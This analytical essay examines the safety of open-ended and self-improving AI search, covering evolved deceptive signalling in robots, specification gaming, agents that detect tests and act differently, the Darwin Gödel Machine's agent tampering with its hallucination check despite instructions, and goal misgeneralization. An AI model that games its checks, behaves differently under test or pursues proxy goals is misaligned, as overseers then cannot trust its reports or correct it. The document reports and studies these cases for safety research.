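*The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) describes robots that foraged in groups of ten. A light-coloured ring at one end of the arena was "food" and a darker ring at the other end was "poison", and the robots could tell the two apart only at close range. Robots gained points for time near the food and lost points for time near the poison. Each robot could emit blue light, which the others saw with their cameras. At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food they crowded around it, and the concentration of blue light revealed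 where the food was. According to National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, the ring had room for only eight robots, so each newcomer could take the place of a robot already there.

By the 50th generation, the robots were much less likely to emit light near the food than elsewhere. Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* reports that after about 500 generations, around 60% never emitted light near food, but around 10% did so most of the time. A third of the robots were strongly drawn to blue light and another third were repelled by it. Mitri and colleagues explain that concealment never became complete because robots gained less from hiding the light as it carried less information, so the pressure to hide weakened until random mutation balanced it.

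It is doubtful that the robots' habit of keeping the light off near one ring counts as a vice. *After 150 years of watching*, an article on the study of animal behaviour, notes that very simple systems can produce behaviour that functions as deception. It suggests comparing deceivers by how complex their deception is or how far it carries over to other contexts. The robots' habit ranks low on both measures. It shows that competition can select for concealment without anyone asking for it, which is the accident Clune described, but not that competition produces an agent with a general disposition to deceive.

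Learning agents show something similar with aggression. In the video game Gathering, agents move around a grid and collect apples for one point each. They can also fire a beam at a rival, and in the version that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes, two hits remove the rival for 25 steps. Hitting a rival earns no points, but it leaves more apples for the attacker. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Joel Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out of the game. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and removed agents stayed out for a long time, and were less aggressive when apples were plentiful and removed agents returned quickly. When learning changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

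Leibo and colleagues also checked which settings were social dilemmas, in which individual incentives work against the common good. Most of those were prisoner's dilemmas, where each agent does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

Other experiments produced cooperation, and the payoffs explain most of the difference. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes groups of ten robots that pushed tokens to a white wall. A robot could move a small token alone and earned one point for it. A large token needed at least two robots but earned a point for every member of the group. When the arena held only large tokens, cooperation evolved in all 20 repetitions. When it also held small ones, groups of unrelated robots always specialized in those, even though two robots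 earned the group ten points by moving a large token together and only two by moving a small token each. Each of the two robots earned one point either way, and large tokens were harder to move. Relatedness within the group affected the outcome, and Floreano and Keller report that even altruism, in which the helper loses by helping, evolved in such experiments.

*Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a 2025 review, describes how mutually beneficial cooperation and altruism towards relatives can emerge in robot swarms. Robots can give up part of their own chances of survival to help others with which they share information. The more closely an individual's interest matches the group's, the better the swarm does what its users want. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* uses the games Gathering and Cleanup to evaluate strategies that language models write as programs. In Cleanup, apples grow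 only if someone keeps a river clean, and each shot of the cleaning beam takes a point from the agent that fires it. Besides points scored, the evaluation measures whether apples remain available late in the game and how much of the time agents avoid being tagged out. Such measures can expose populations whose agents score well by attacking one another.

Competition also makes behaviour unstable. Floreano and Keller describe predator and prey robots that evolved against each other in populations of 80, with no strategy lasting. The predators became so good at catching prey that they lost the ability to avoid walls, since the chase usually ended before they reached one. Later, after the prey began racing along the walls, predators evolved to back against a wall and wait. The predators' bodies reflected less infrared light than the white surface, so the prey's sensors detected them too late.

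All of these experiments took place in worlds that people had designed, with fixed rules, so ordinary training can produce hostile behaviour too. But people can correct it in a world they designed, for example by making the apples in Gathering grow faster. In an AI-GA, the generator would set the supply of apples, and a world of scarcity would meet Clune's proposed standard for environments as readily as a world of plenty, provided agents learned something there. It is an open question whether such a generator would drift toward scarcity or plenty.

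### Opacity

Clune also thinks building an AI piece by piece is safer, because the builders know roughly what each module is for. An AI-GA would probably produce one very large black box. He says safety depends most on understanding an AI at about the time it becomes powerful, and that working out how an evolved mind functions could take years.

He then concedes much of the point. Neural networks in 2019 were already very hard to understand, though they were tiny compared with what general AI would need. Once networks are large enough, he writes, it may not matter that those an AI-GA produces are even harder to understand. This concession matters more now, because human-designed networks have become enormous, and knowing a network's architecture explains little of what it has learned.

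One of Clune's examples suggests that an AI-GA's training data could be opaque, as well as its networks. His group built Generative Teaching Networks, in which one neural network makes the training data for another. The student network learned to recognize handwritten digits four times faster from the generated images than from real ones, but to a person the generated images looked nothing like digits. People overseeing ordinary training can at least look at the data. If an AI-GA used data like this, they could understand neither the data nor the network. As a remedy, Clune mentions confining the generator to worlds with familiar physics, which would also make the search easier but would rule out some environments.

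Evidence elsewhere in the paper counts against the concern, though Clune presents it for another purpose. He and his colleagues evolved networks that draw pictures while people kept changing the goal. These networks were smaller, more modular and more hierarchical than those from a search with a fixed goal. For instance, one could enlarge a whole face or a single eye. A network with separable parts should be easier to study, so a search with changing goals may sometimes produce more comprehensible networks. A result from small picture-drawing networks is limited evidence, but it shows that a process can be hard to predict and still produce networks with a readable structure.

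### Suffering among simulated agents

Clune's last concern is for the agents. He sees no good reason to think that sufficiently complex AI could never have feelings. In his thought experiment, a simulation of a human brain and body, accurate down to the last particle, would probably feel what the original feels. This concern applies to any way of building AI, but he says AI-GAs are a special case because they follow the example of evolution, which caused immense animal suffering on the way to human intelligence. He asks, without answering, whether it would be right to run algorithms that cause suffering if that helped to produce general AI, and whether society should ban them in favour of others.

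The argument assumes that a program would reproduce whatever caused suffering in evolution. A POET walker loses points when it falls, but there is no evidence that it suffers. If losing points were enough to cause pain, an agent learning Go would suffer too, and the problem would not be specific to generated worlds. AI-GAs could still differ from ordinary training in two ways. First, an AI-GA designs its own learners, so if some state resembling pain made agents learn better, the search might select for it without anyone intending it, and the opacity of the result would make it hard to detect. Second, the number of agents could be very large. POET's main experiments already scored about 10,000 altered networks at every training step and discarded nearly all of them. Training on fixed tasks can involve similar numbers, though, so this second difference is only one of degree.

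### Publishing a dangerous idea

Clune defends promoting a method he considers more dangerous. He argues that technology does more good than harm on the whole, though this one might be an exception, and that society can prepare better if it knows about the method. He also finds it hard to imagine that humanity would leave the fastest route to general AI unexplored. He says that very intelligent people disagreed with his decision to publish, and urges AI-GA researchers to do safety research themselves.

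The appeal to inevitability fits awkwardly with the rest of the paper. Clune says that very few scientists were working on AI-GAs. He asks the field to shift a substantial share of its effort to them because he considers the two approaches roughly equally promising, and he says even a 1% to 5% chance that AI-GAs would come first would justify proportionate resources. That request makes sense only if persuasion can affect the pace of the work. If it can, even someone who thinks the technology is certain to arrive might prefer it to arrive later, when safety research is further along. The case for openness supports warning people about the method, but not recruiting them to work on it.

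### The idea returns with pretrained models

For several years after 2019, developers built the most capable AI systems by choosing an architecture and a learning algorithm by hand, training very large networks on human writing, and then training them further on particular tasks. This approach was neither an AI-GA nor an assembly of dozens of separately designed modules. Agents that start from such pretrained models, like SIMA 2, have largely displaced those that learn everything in simulated worlds. Clune had allowed for part of this when he suggested giving an environment generator access to the internet, so that the resulting AI would be better at solving human problems and easier to communicate with.

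All three pillars have since returned in a different form, in which pretrained models propose the candidates. For the learning algorithm, the search in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* found a recipe that trained a small language model to a set standard in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the baseline. Evolutionary search, which builds on earlier attempts, did significantly better than picking the best of the same number of independent attempts. Environments are still partly made by hand. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) describes companies that hire experts to build simulated workplaces with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI laboratories buy thousands of these, and AI agents increasingly help to make them.

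This is some way from a simple algorithm that bootstraps itself. A pretrained model starts with concepts that people wrote down, so the danger of an entirely alien intelligence is probably smaller than Clune feared. But even ordinary training can shift the model's values. Conitzer mentions models that, after harmless training in reasoning, use that reasoning to justify breaking their own safety rules.

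People now usually call the idea by an older name, recursive self-improvement, in which one AI builds a better AI, which builds a better one still. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, uses the term only for research that needs no human intervention. It says that AI systems write code, run experiments and in some projects propose ideas, but that people still set the priorities and judge the results.

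### Recursive

Clune is now pursuing the idea commercially through Recursive, a company he co-founded, which emerged in May 2026 with $650 million in funding. Brandom (2026) reports in *What happens when AI starts building itself?* that longtime AI researchers, including Richard Socher and Peter Norvig, lead the company. Recursive aims to build a model that finds its own weaknesses and redesigns itself to fix them without human involvement. In July, it announced a $410 million agreement with Amazon for computing infrastructure.

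The argument on Recursive's home page is close to that of the 2019 paper. Biological and cultural evolution both accumulated archives of varied discoveries, each building on earlier ones, and the company says that such processes have no upper limit. It also says that automated methods replace hand-designed ones as computing power grows. It concludes that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms, starting with AI research and moving on to other sciences. In a short paragraph on the page in May 2026, the company promised to prioritize safety throughout and make sure that the system helps humanity flourish, but it named no method, test or condition for stopping.

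Clune gives a fuller account in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He writes that he has lost sleep over the question, but he expects superintelligence to cure diseases and create abundance, and thinks these benefits outweigh the risks. He repeats that self-improving AI is inevitable, and concludes that people who care about safety should work on it. He also argues, as he did not in 2019, that open-ended search can itself find surprising abilities and failures in advanced models, so that developers can fix them. He and others at the company have built such tools, which gives the argument some support. He commits to scaling safety work "as needed" but does not say who would decide what is needed.

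By late 2026, the programme had produced the company's first model. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* presents a coding model small enough to run on a laptop, which people and agents built from scratch in under four months. The company's "Eureka Machine" proposes ideas, implements and tests them, and uses the results to choose the next experiment. It started from a design with 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), 3 billion of them active at a time, and tried various layouts before arriving at one with 40 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active. It also helped with the training recipe and wrote much of the code that makes Flint fast.

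That commercial product uses Clune's first two pillars, but people set its targets. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* explains that the initial test problems suited automation because they had clear metrics and scoring that the company could harden against cheating. On one of them, training a small language model on a tight budget, the system reached the previous record's level 1.3 times faster. Clune calls this the target-task approach, which he recommended for close goals and expected to fail for distant ones.

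Flint is also not evidence that the process is self-reinforcing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a useful test, which is whether the improvements from one cycle increase the capacity to make more. A faster laptop model passes only if it, or what the machine learned while building it, improves the next round of research. Recursive presents this kind of self-reinforcing improvement as its goal and Flint as the starting point.

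### What would make it safe

Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, objects in particular to the company's description of its work as "safe", because nobody understands clearly enough what recursive self-improvement would lead to for the word to mean much. In October 2026, at an event held by the safety organization FAR.AI, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The proposals ranged from fixing computer security weaknesses to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

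He thinks the members were imagining different futures. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI, still acting through computers. Others pictured AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow. AI might also think in concepts that people cannot grasp, and asking for human feedback would then be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Better computer security would help in the first case and do little in the last. Some insiders expect far less change. Conitzer quotes a post from Anthropic predicting that elections, drug trials and other slow processes would still set the pace of change for most people.

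Conitzer is also sceptical about leaving alignment research to AI, which he calls a "Hail Mary" approach. If humans hand over that work entirely, their last alignment task is to build the AI that does it, and they would have to get that right without understanding the dangers. This criticism only partly applies to Clune, whose tools look for faults in existing models so that people can respond. It applies more strongly if the process becomes too fast or complex for people to keep up, as it could if Recursive achieves the endless innovation it talks about.

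His analysis of the decision to launch bears on Clune's claim of inevitability. Two developers each choose whether to launch. Launching brings a developer a benefit of 1, and each launch causes both developers an expected damage of r. If the damages add up, launching changes a developer's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other does, so each launches if r is below 1. If both launch, each gets 1 − 2r, which is worse than the 0 each would get if both abstained when r is above 1/2. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 1/2 and 1. When r is above 1, launching is a mistake even for a purely selfish developer.

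The result changes if the damages are not additive, for instance because such processes either always end in catastrophe or never do. With r at 3/2, a developer who abstains while the other launches gets −3/2, and one who also launches gets −1/2. Each developer then does best to launch if the other launches and to abstain if the other abstains, and both get 0 if neither launches. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be highly flammable. Each might as well light candles if the other is going to, but both would be better off if neither did.

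Clune assumes the other developer will launch. In this version of the game, that belief makes launching rational, and if both developers hold it, they reach the worse of two stable outcomes. Clune could reply that a careful developer lowers the risk, which the game leaves out because r is the same whoever launches. But if one launch is enough to cause catastrophe, a careful project cannot lower the risk merely by running alongside a reckless one. The careful developer would have to replace the reckless project or persuade its developers to adopt safer methods.

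## From the designer's aim to the agent's goals

Even a careful developer has to turn an intention into a program, and the program then has to produce agents that behave as the developer meant. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels in this process. The *ideal objective* is what the designer wants, including requirements that usually go unstated, such as that nobody gets hurt. The *explicit incentives* are what the search actually rewards. The *agent incentives* are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn for themselves. The second level can fail to match the first, and the third can fail to match the second.

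### Three levels and three kinds of problem

Ecoffet and colleagues connect these levels to a classification of safety problems that Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini published in 2018. In a *specification problem*, a system does well by its own rules but doesn't do what its designer wanted. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dirt might puncture its bag and collect the same dirt for ever. In a *robustness problem*, a change in conditions makes a system behave unsafely. A vacuum that never encountered a vase in training might break one. In an *assurance problem*, people have difficulty understanding or controlling a system. Engineers may be unable to tell what the vacuum is trying to do, or to switch it off safely.

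Specification problems arise between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives. Robustness problems arise between the explicit incentives and the agent incentives, because a goal that served an agent well in training can stop making sense outside it. Assurance problems mostly concern the agent incentives, which nobody wrote down, so people have to work out what they are and whether they give the agent a reason to resist being turned off.

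Suppose a company trains the vacuum in simulated houses. Its ideal objective is clean floors with nothing broken. Its explicit incentive is a point for every gram of dirt that enters the bag, which doesn't penalize broken vases or rule out the punctured bag. Even if the company corrects both faults in the reward, the agent may still learn the wrong goal. If all the simulated dirt was dark and all the floors were pale, a robot that seeks dark patches earns as much as one that seeks dirt. In a home with a black rug, it will keep vacuuming the rug. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization and have produced it in experiments. The company would struggle to discover it before selling the robot, since both goals lead to the same behaviour in every training house.

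None of this requires open-ended training, but Ecoffet and colleagues find that open-ended training differs mainly at the middle level, the explicit incentive. In ordinary training, the incentive nearly always translates the designer's aim directly. For example, someone who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, it is often what they call a "speculative hypothesis" about which creative forces will eventually produce something the designer wants.

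The vacuum company could switch to an environment generator that invents houses and keeps each new one if it differs from earlier houses and some current robot can learn from it. This rule does not mention clean floors. The company is guessing that robots trained on such a series of houses will become good at housework. If the guess is wrong, the mistake is hard to see by reading the rule. An engineer can notice that "grams of dirt" leaves out vases, but "new and learnable" deliberately leaves out almost everything, so no single omission stands out.

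Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to a research funder or an economic regulator. A regulator sets the rules under which companies compete but doesn't decide what they sell. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that safety problems may be harder to solve in open-ended search than in a search for a known target.

Most existing systems combine direct and indirect incentives. POET's rule for scoring walkers directly specified what they should do, while its rule for admitting new obstacle courses was based on a guess about what would be worth learning. Designers have to get both rules right, although the framework puts them on a single level.

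### When the rules reward the wrong thing

Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures have long known that the rules they set can easily fail to serve their purpose. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked these researchers for first-hand accounts, received 90, and published 32 in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They say the most common surprise is probably that experimenters selected for something other than what they intended. The published accounts illustrate how this happens, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because they are a collection of the best stories.

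In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks controlling their joints. He hoped they would learn to walk or crawl, and scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Some also somersaulted on the way down, which carried them further. Falling was a simpler way to gain speed than walking, and it counted equally toward the score. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

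GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code and selecting the versions that pass more tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, in which nothing is out of order. In another experiment, the scoring code compared each version's output with correct answers stored in files. One version deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to every version. Changing the test would have prevented the empty list, but preventing the deletion required storing the answers where the program couldn't reach them.

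Both searches had a fixed target. Charles Ofria worked with a system closer to open-ended evolution, in which small programs copy themselves and compete to do so fastest. He wanted to study how the programs cope with high mutation rates, so he tried to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

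Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. He changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms then evolved to perform, only some of the time, the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main population and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

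These organisms were far too simple to intend deception. The test removed the fast replicators it could detect, so only those it could not detect remained. The same can happen in ordinary training if developers repeatedly use one test to decide which agents to keep. The problem is the same in a search that never ends, but worse, because selection has more time to work. A safety filter inside the search is therefore also one of the search's explicit incentives, whatever the designer intended.

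### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI had two teams of one to three agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. The arena contained walls, movable boxes and two ramps, and agents could grab objects or lock them in place. At each time step, hiders earned a point if all of them were hidden and lost one if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite score. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of the game, and nobody scored during that time. Agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

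The program randomized the arena from game to game, but most new challenges came from the opponents, because each strategy one side developed gave the other side a new problem. After about 25 million games, hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, seekers were using ramps to climb into the shelters. Ten million games later, hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building anything.

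Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it across the arena to the shelter. The simulator let players push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, and any box they held moved with them. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter.

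Packt Hub's summary of the results lists three more surprises. Hiders exploited a flaw in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it endlessly. OpenAI says that agents often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

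The researchers wanted agents to learn skills that matter to people, such as using tools, and guessed that competition would teach them. They were right, since the agents learned to build shelters and use ramps without being rewarded for either. But the same incentive also produced box surfing. The reward rule did not distinguish surfing from the intended skills, because a seeker that surfs to a shelter does find the hiders. The score described the game correctly, and the flaw was in the simulated world, whereas in Sims's experiment the score itself was a poor description of walking.

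People had built that world by hand, so the problem is not peculiar to open-ended training. However, they had only one set of physical rules to check for flaws. If a generator makes worlds from a learned model, the flaws could differ from one world to the next. Baker and colleagues say future research should look for ways to generate environments without such unwanted behaviour. They also acknowledge that their own game is limited and that its agents would probably not go beyond the six strategies already observed.

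### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In hide-and-seek, the agents could exploit the world but could not change their own software. The Darwin Gödel Machine can change part of its own. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

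Each agent in the system consists of a pretrained language model, which never changes, and Python code. The code determines which tools the model has and how it approaches a task, such as whether it makes several attempts and chooses the best. The search starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each iteration, the program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent studies records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The program tests the resulting agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

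After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real faults in open-source software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new code also helped other models. It raised the SWE-bench score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, from 19.0% to 59.5%. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents. A version of the search that kept only the latest agent did worse, which suggests that the archive of earlier agents was useful.

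Zhang and colleagues wanted a system that gets better at improving itself, but their tests measured how well it repaired other people's software. They acknowledge that they assumed the two abilities go together, since rewriting one's own code is also a programming task. They have some evidence for this, because progress soon tapered off when the original agent made all the modifications and improvements in coding could not feed back into the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another group's system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which instead guides its search by the productivity of a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants.

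In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to try to stop the underlying model from pretending it had used tools, which it sometimes did. For example, it might write out the results of software tests it had never run, and later rely on them as if they were real. The researchers scored agents from 0 to 2 on how well they prevented this, and ran the search for 150 iterations. One agent reached 1.67 through real improvements. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two changes in its line of descent, without solving the problem. It had interfered with the evidence that the check relied on, despite instructions to leave that evidence alone.

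The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents because they had found that agents gamed the check more often when they could see it. They also ran every agent in a sandbox (an environment isolated from other computer systems) with strict time limits and restricted internet access. The archive recorded each change to the code. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, the company that developed the system with Clune's university laboratory, this record allowed the researchers to catch the gaming quickly.

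Zhang and colleagues report no harmful or malicious behaviour, and say they are confident that the work was never unsafe but that larger versions could be. They relate the gamed check to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Sakana AI adds that more work is needed to stop such systems from trying to cheat at all. Zhang and colleagues also think the same method might discover better safeguards if its scoring rewarded them. One of their suggestions is to give the system a part that it cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

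This kind of exploit is not new, since GenProg had already interfered with its own scoring on a fixed task, but the consequences could be different in the Darwin Gödel Machine. People could inspect GenProg's output, a repaired program, before using it. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive writes its successors, and because the search favours high scorers as parents, an undetected exploit would probably have spread. The agents in this version of the system could not alter the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions systems, including Hyperagents, whose self-modification procedure can itself be edited. If agents can change the explicit incentives, checking those incentives at the start of a run is no longer enough.

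### From incentives to goals

A search can also reward exactly what its designer intended and still produce agents that want something else. The usual example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and reproduced, but it produced people with desires that used to lead to survival and reproduction. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation, although hunger evolved to make people get enough energy. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but people can now satisfy it while using contraception.

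Most discussions of AI safety treat this example as a warning, but Ecoffet and colleagues also find hope in it. They ask how evolution would look if somebody had set it up to produce beneficial general intelligence, as AI-GA researchers hope to do. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, not to be intelligent or beneficial, yet human intelligence appeared. Reasoning first helped people survive, and later let them question their own desires and build institutions with other purposes. A society designed only to maximize reproduction would have little use for justice, love or creativity. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore argue that nearly everything of moral worth exists because people transcended the incentives of the process that made them, and that it may even be desirable for the agents of an open-ended search to do the same.

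This position is unusual in AI safety, where researchers mostly try to keep an AI's goals close to a carefully chosen objective. One reason for that caution is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's capability and its goals are independent. In the standard example, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips takes over the planet's resources to make more of them. It could understand that its goal is trivial and still have no reason to change it. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that the thesis has fairly strong philosophical support and that such a machine seems possible. Their argument is consistent with the thesis, which is about which combinations of capability and goals are possible, because some agents might still outgrow their original goals.

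The explicit incentives of an open-ended search often make terrible goals for an agent. Nobody should want a powerful AI whose only aim is to copy itself, or to behave differently from all its predecessors. Designers who train an agent with a well-chosen reward hope it will adopt the reward's purpose as its own, but in much open-ended search they have to hope the agent won't adopt the search's incentive as its goal. This looks like a difference in kind, at least when survival or novelty drives the search. The difference is absent when a system like POET gives its agents an ordinary task reward.

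However, human history is weak evidence that this hope will be fulfilled. People approve of what humanity has become, but they judge it by human values, which came from the same divergence. An AI that came to value something new would presumably approve of the change too, and its designers might be horrified. They need an agent that moves away from the explicit incentives and towards the ideal objective, and the evolutionary story doesn't explain why it would move in that direction.

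Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that capable agents might reason their way to the same moral conclusions as people if moral realism, the view that moral claims can be objectively true, is correct. But an agent could recognize a moral truth without caring about it, as the orthogonality thesis implies. Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim to have settled this, and they offer few confident recommendations.

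### Is evolution good evidence about AI?

The pessimistic version of the analogy has become one of the best-known arguments for AI risk. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare predicting what a powerful AI will want with predicting, in advance, that evolution would produce peacocks with enormous tails and people who enjoy ice cream. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, objects that the analogy is not evidence about AI systems. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, the optimist replies that experience contradicts the pessimist, because people routinely train neural networks for very specific tasks.

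Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a more detailed case against the analogy. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities that makes existing safety methods inadequate, comparable to the leap in abilities from earlier animals to humans. Pope says the human leap happened because, for most of evolutionary history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once culture could preserve even one part in ten thousand of that learning, knowledge accumulated roughly 100,000 times faster than genes could change. AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, so Pope expects no comparable leap in AI.

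Pope separately argues that the gap between human values and reproduction is not evidence about how a trained network's goals will carry over to new situations. In the usual analogy, evolution trained people in one environment and they now misbehave in another. Pope objects that each person's brain learns from scratch in the world that person is born into. People who grow up with contraception are new training runs of much the same learning system on different data, rather than old systems facing new inputs, so it is unsurprising that they turn out differently.

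To reproduce evolution's result by the same mechanism, a developer would have to build a learner whose own training signal did not include the goals the developer cared about, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process that designed it, and then let it run unsupervised. Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this, because it would be inefficient and dangerous.

The essay also appeared as *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, where readers raised objections in the comments. One pointed out that animals pass on a good deal without genes, such as by teaching their young, so the barrier that culture removed cannot have been absolute. Another thought that the AI industry as a whole might meet the three conditions even if no single developer did. Companies start new training runs, often with training signals that do not include human values. Competition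 for funding and benchmark scores acts as a weak outer selection process on the results, and some companies will supervise their runs poorly.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes the premise that evolution failed. It argues that human intelligence has been a huge success by evolution's measure, since there are now so many people, and that if intelligent species commonly lost interest in reproducing, there should be traces of earlier ones that died out. This is a fair reply to the claim that diverging goals must lead to disaster. But a large population shows only that human desires have still led to plenty of children, not that people want what natural selection rewarded. It therefore offers little reassurance to a designer who cares about the agents' goals as well as their numbers.

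Pope's argument is persuasive for ordinary language models, in which training directly adjusts the network that will later act, but less so for open-ended search. A complete AI-generating algorithm would deliberately copy the two-level structure, with an outer search that designs learning algorithms and reward functions for inner learners. The first of Pope's conditions would hold if those reward functions contained nothing about human aims, while supervision would be up to the developer.

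The second condition is the least likely. Pope doubts that such a large imbalance would ever be efficient. He cites a method that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of that inner-loop computation. Current systems also avoid the waste that Pope thinks caused the human leap. POET copies trained networks from course to course, and agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine inherit their ancestors' code.

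Pope's point about separate training runs may strengthen the worry about goals. If the same kind of learner acquires different values in different surroundings, it matters a great deal how those surroundings are chosen. People choose them in ordinary training, but in open-ended training the generator sets them and keeps changing them. The evolutionary example would then be evidence about how values depend on a curriculum. That lesson is narrower than the one Yudkowsky and Soares draw, but it applies directly to generated worlds.

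*The Selfish Machine* attributes to optimists the argument that there is no reason to expect AI systems to want dominance as humans do, because natural selection will not have produced them. This is less reassuring about a search that copies agents, varies them and keeps the ones that survive than about a network that learns from labelled pictures. Whether such a search produces hostile traits depends on what it rewards.

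Animal breeding may be a better comparison for ordinary training than wild evolution. Ecoffet and colleagues note that breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs, and that selecting foxes for tameness produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. In both cases, breeders chose parents that had the trait they wanted. Nobody makes that choice in an open-ended search whose only rules are novelty and survival, although developers could breed from its products afterwards. Foxes and dogs are also much less capable than their breeders, so this example doesn't settle whether the method would work on an agent that understood what the breeder was looking for.

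Pope's earlier essay *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) recommends looking at how people acquire values during their lives. In this analogy, the brain's reward system corresponds to the training signal, and what a person comes to care about corresponds to the agent's goal. A contributor to the discussion in *The evolution argument sucks* agrees that this is closer than evolution to how language models learn, since brains and language models are both networks that start out largely random and change through prediction and reward. But the contributor thinks experiments on actual models are more informative than either analogy.

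## Goal misgeneralization: skilled agents that pursue the wrong goal

The robot that keeps vacuuming a black rug is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays skilled in new situations but pursues an unintended goal, even though its training reward was correct. The agent has learned a proxy goal that produces nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

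### Wrong goals, wrong rewards and incompetence

An agent that DeepMind studied shows how a wrong goal differs from incompetence. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode, in a 3D world full of obstacles. It earned reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, a bot that knew the order sometimes accompanied it and could drop out partway. The agent learned to follow the bot, remember the order and carry on alone.

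*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agent behaved after two different changes. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is plain incompetence. When they replaced its partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the partner around the obstacles, collecting one penalty after another and doing far worse than a player acting at random. Nobody had designed the agent to fail like this or rewarded it for following, although its training did include predicting where the partner was. The agent could also see its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop.

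A badly written reward and goal misgeneralization affect the score differently. Karl Sims's virtual creatures fell over instead of walking, and his rule gave them high scores for it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both faults can occur together, when a developer rewards the wrong thing and the agent then learns to pursue something else.

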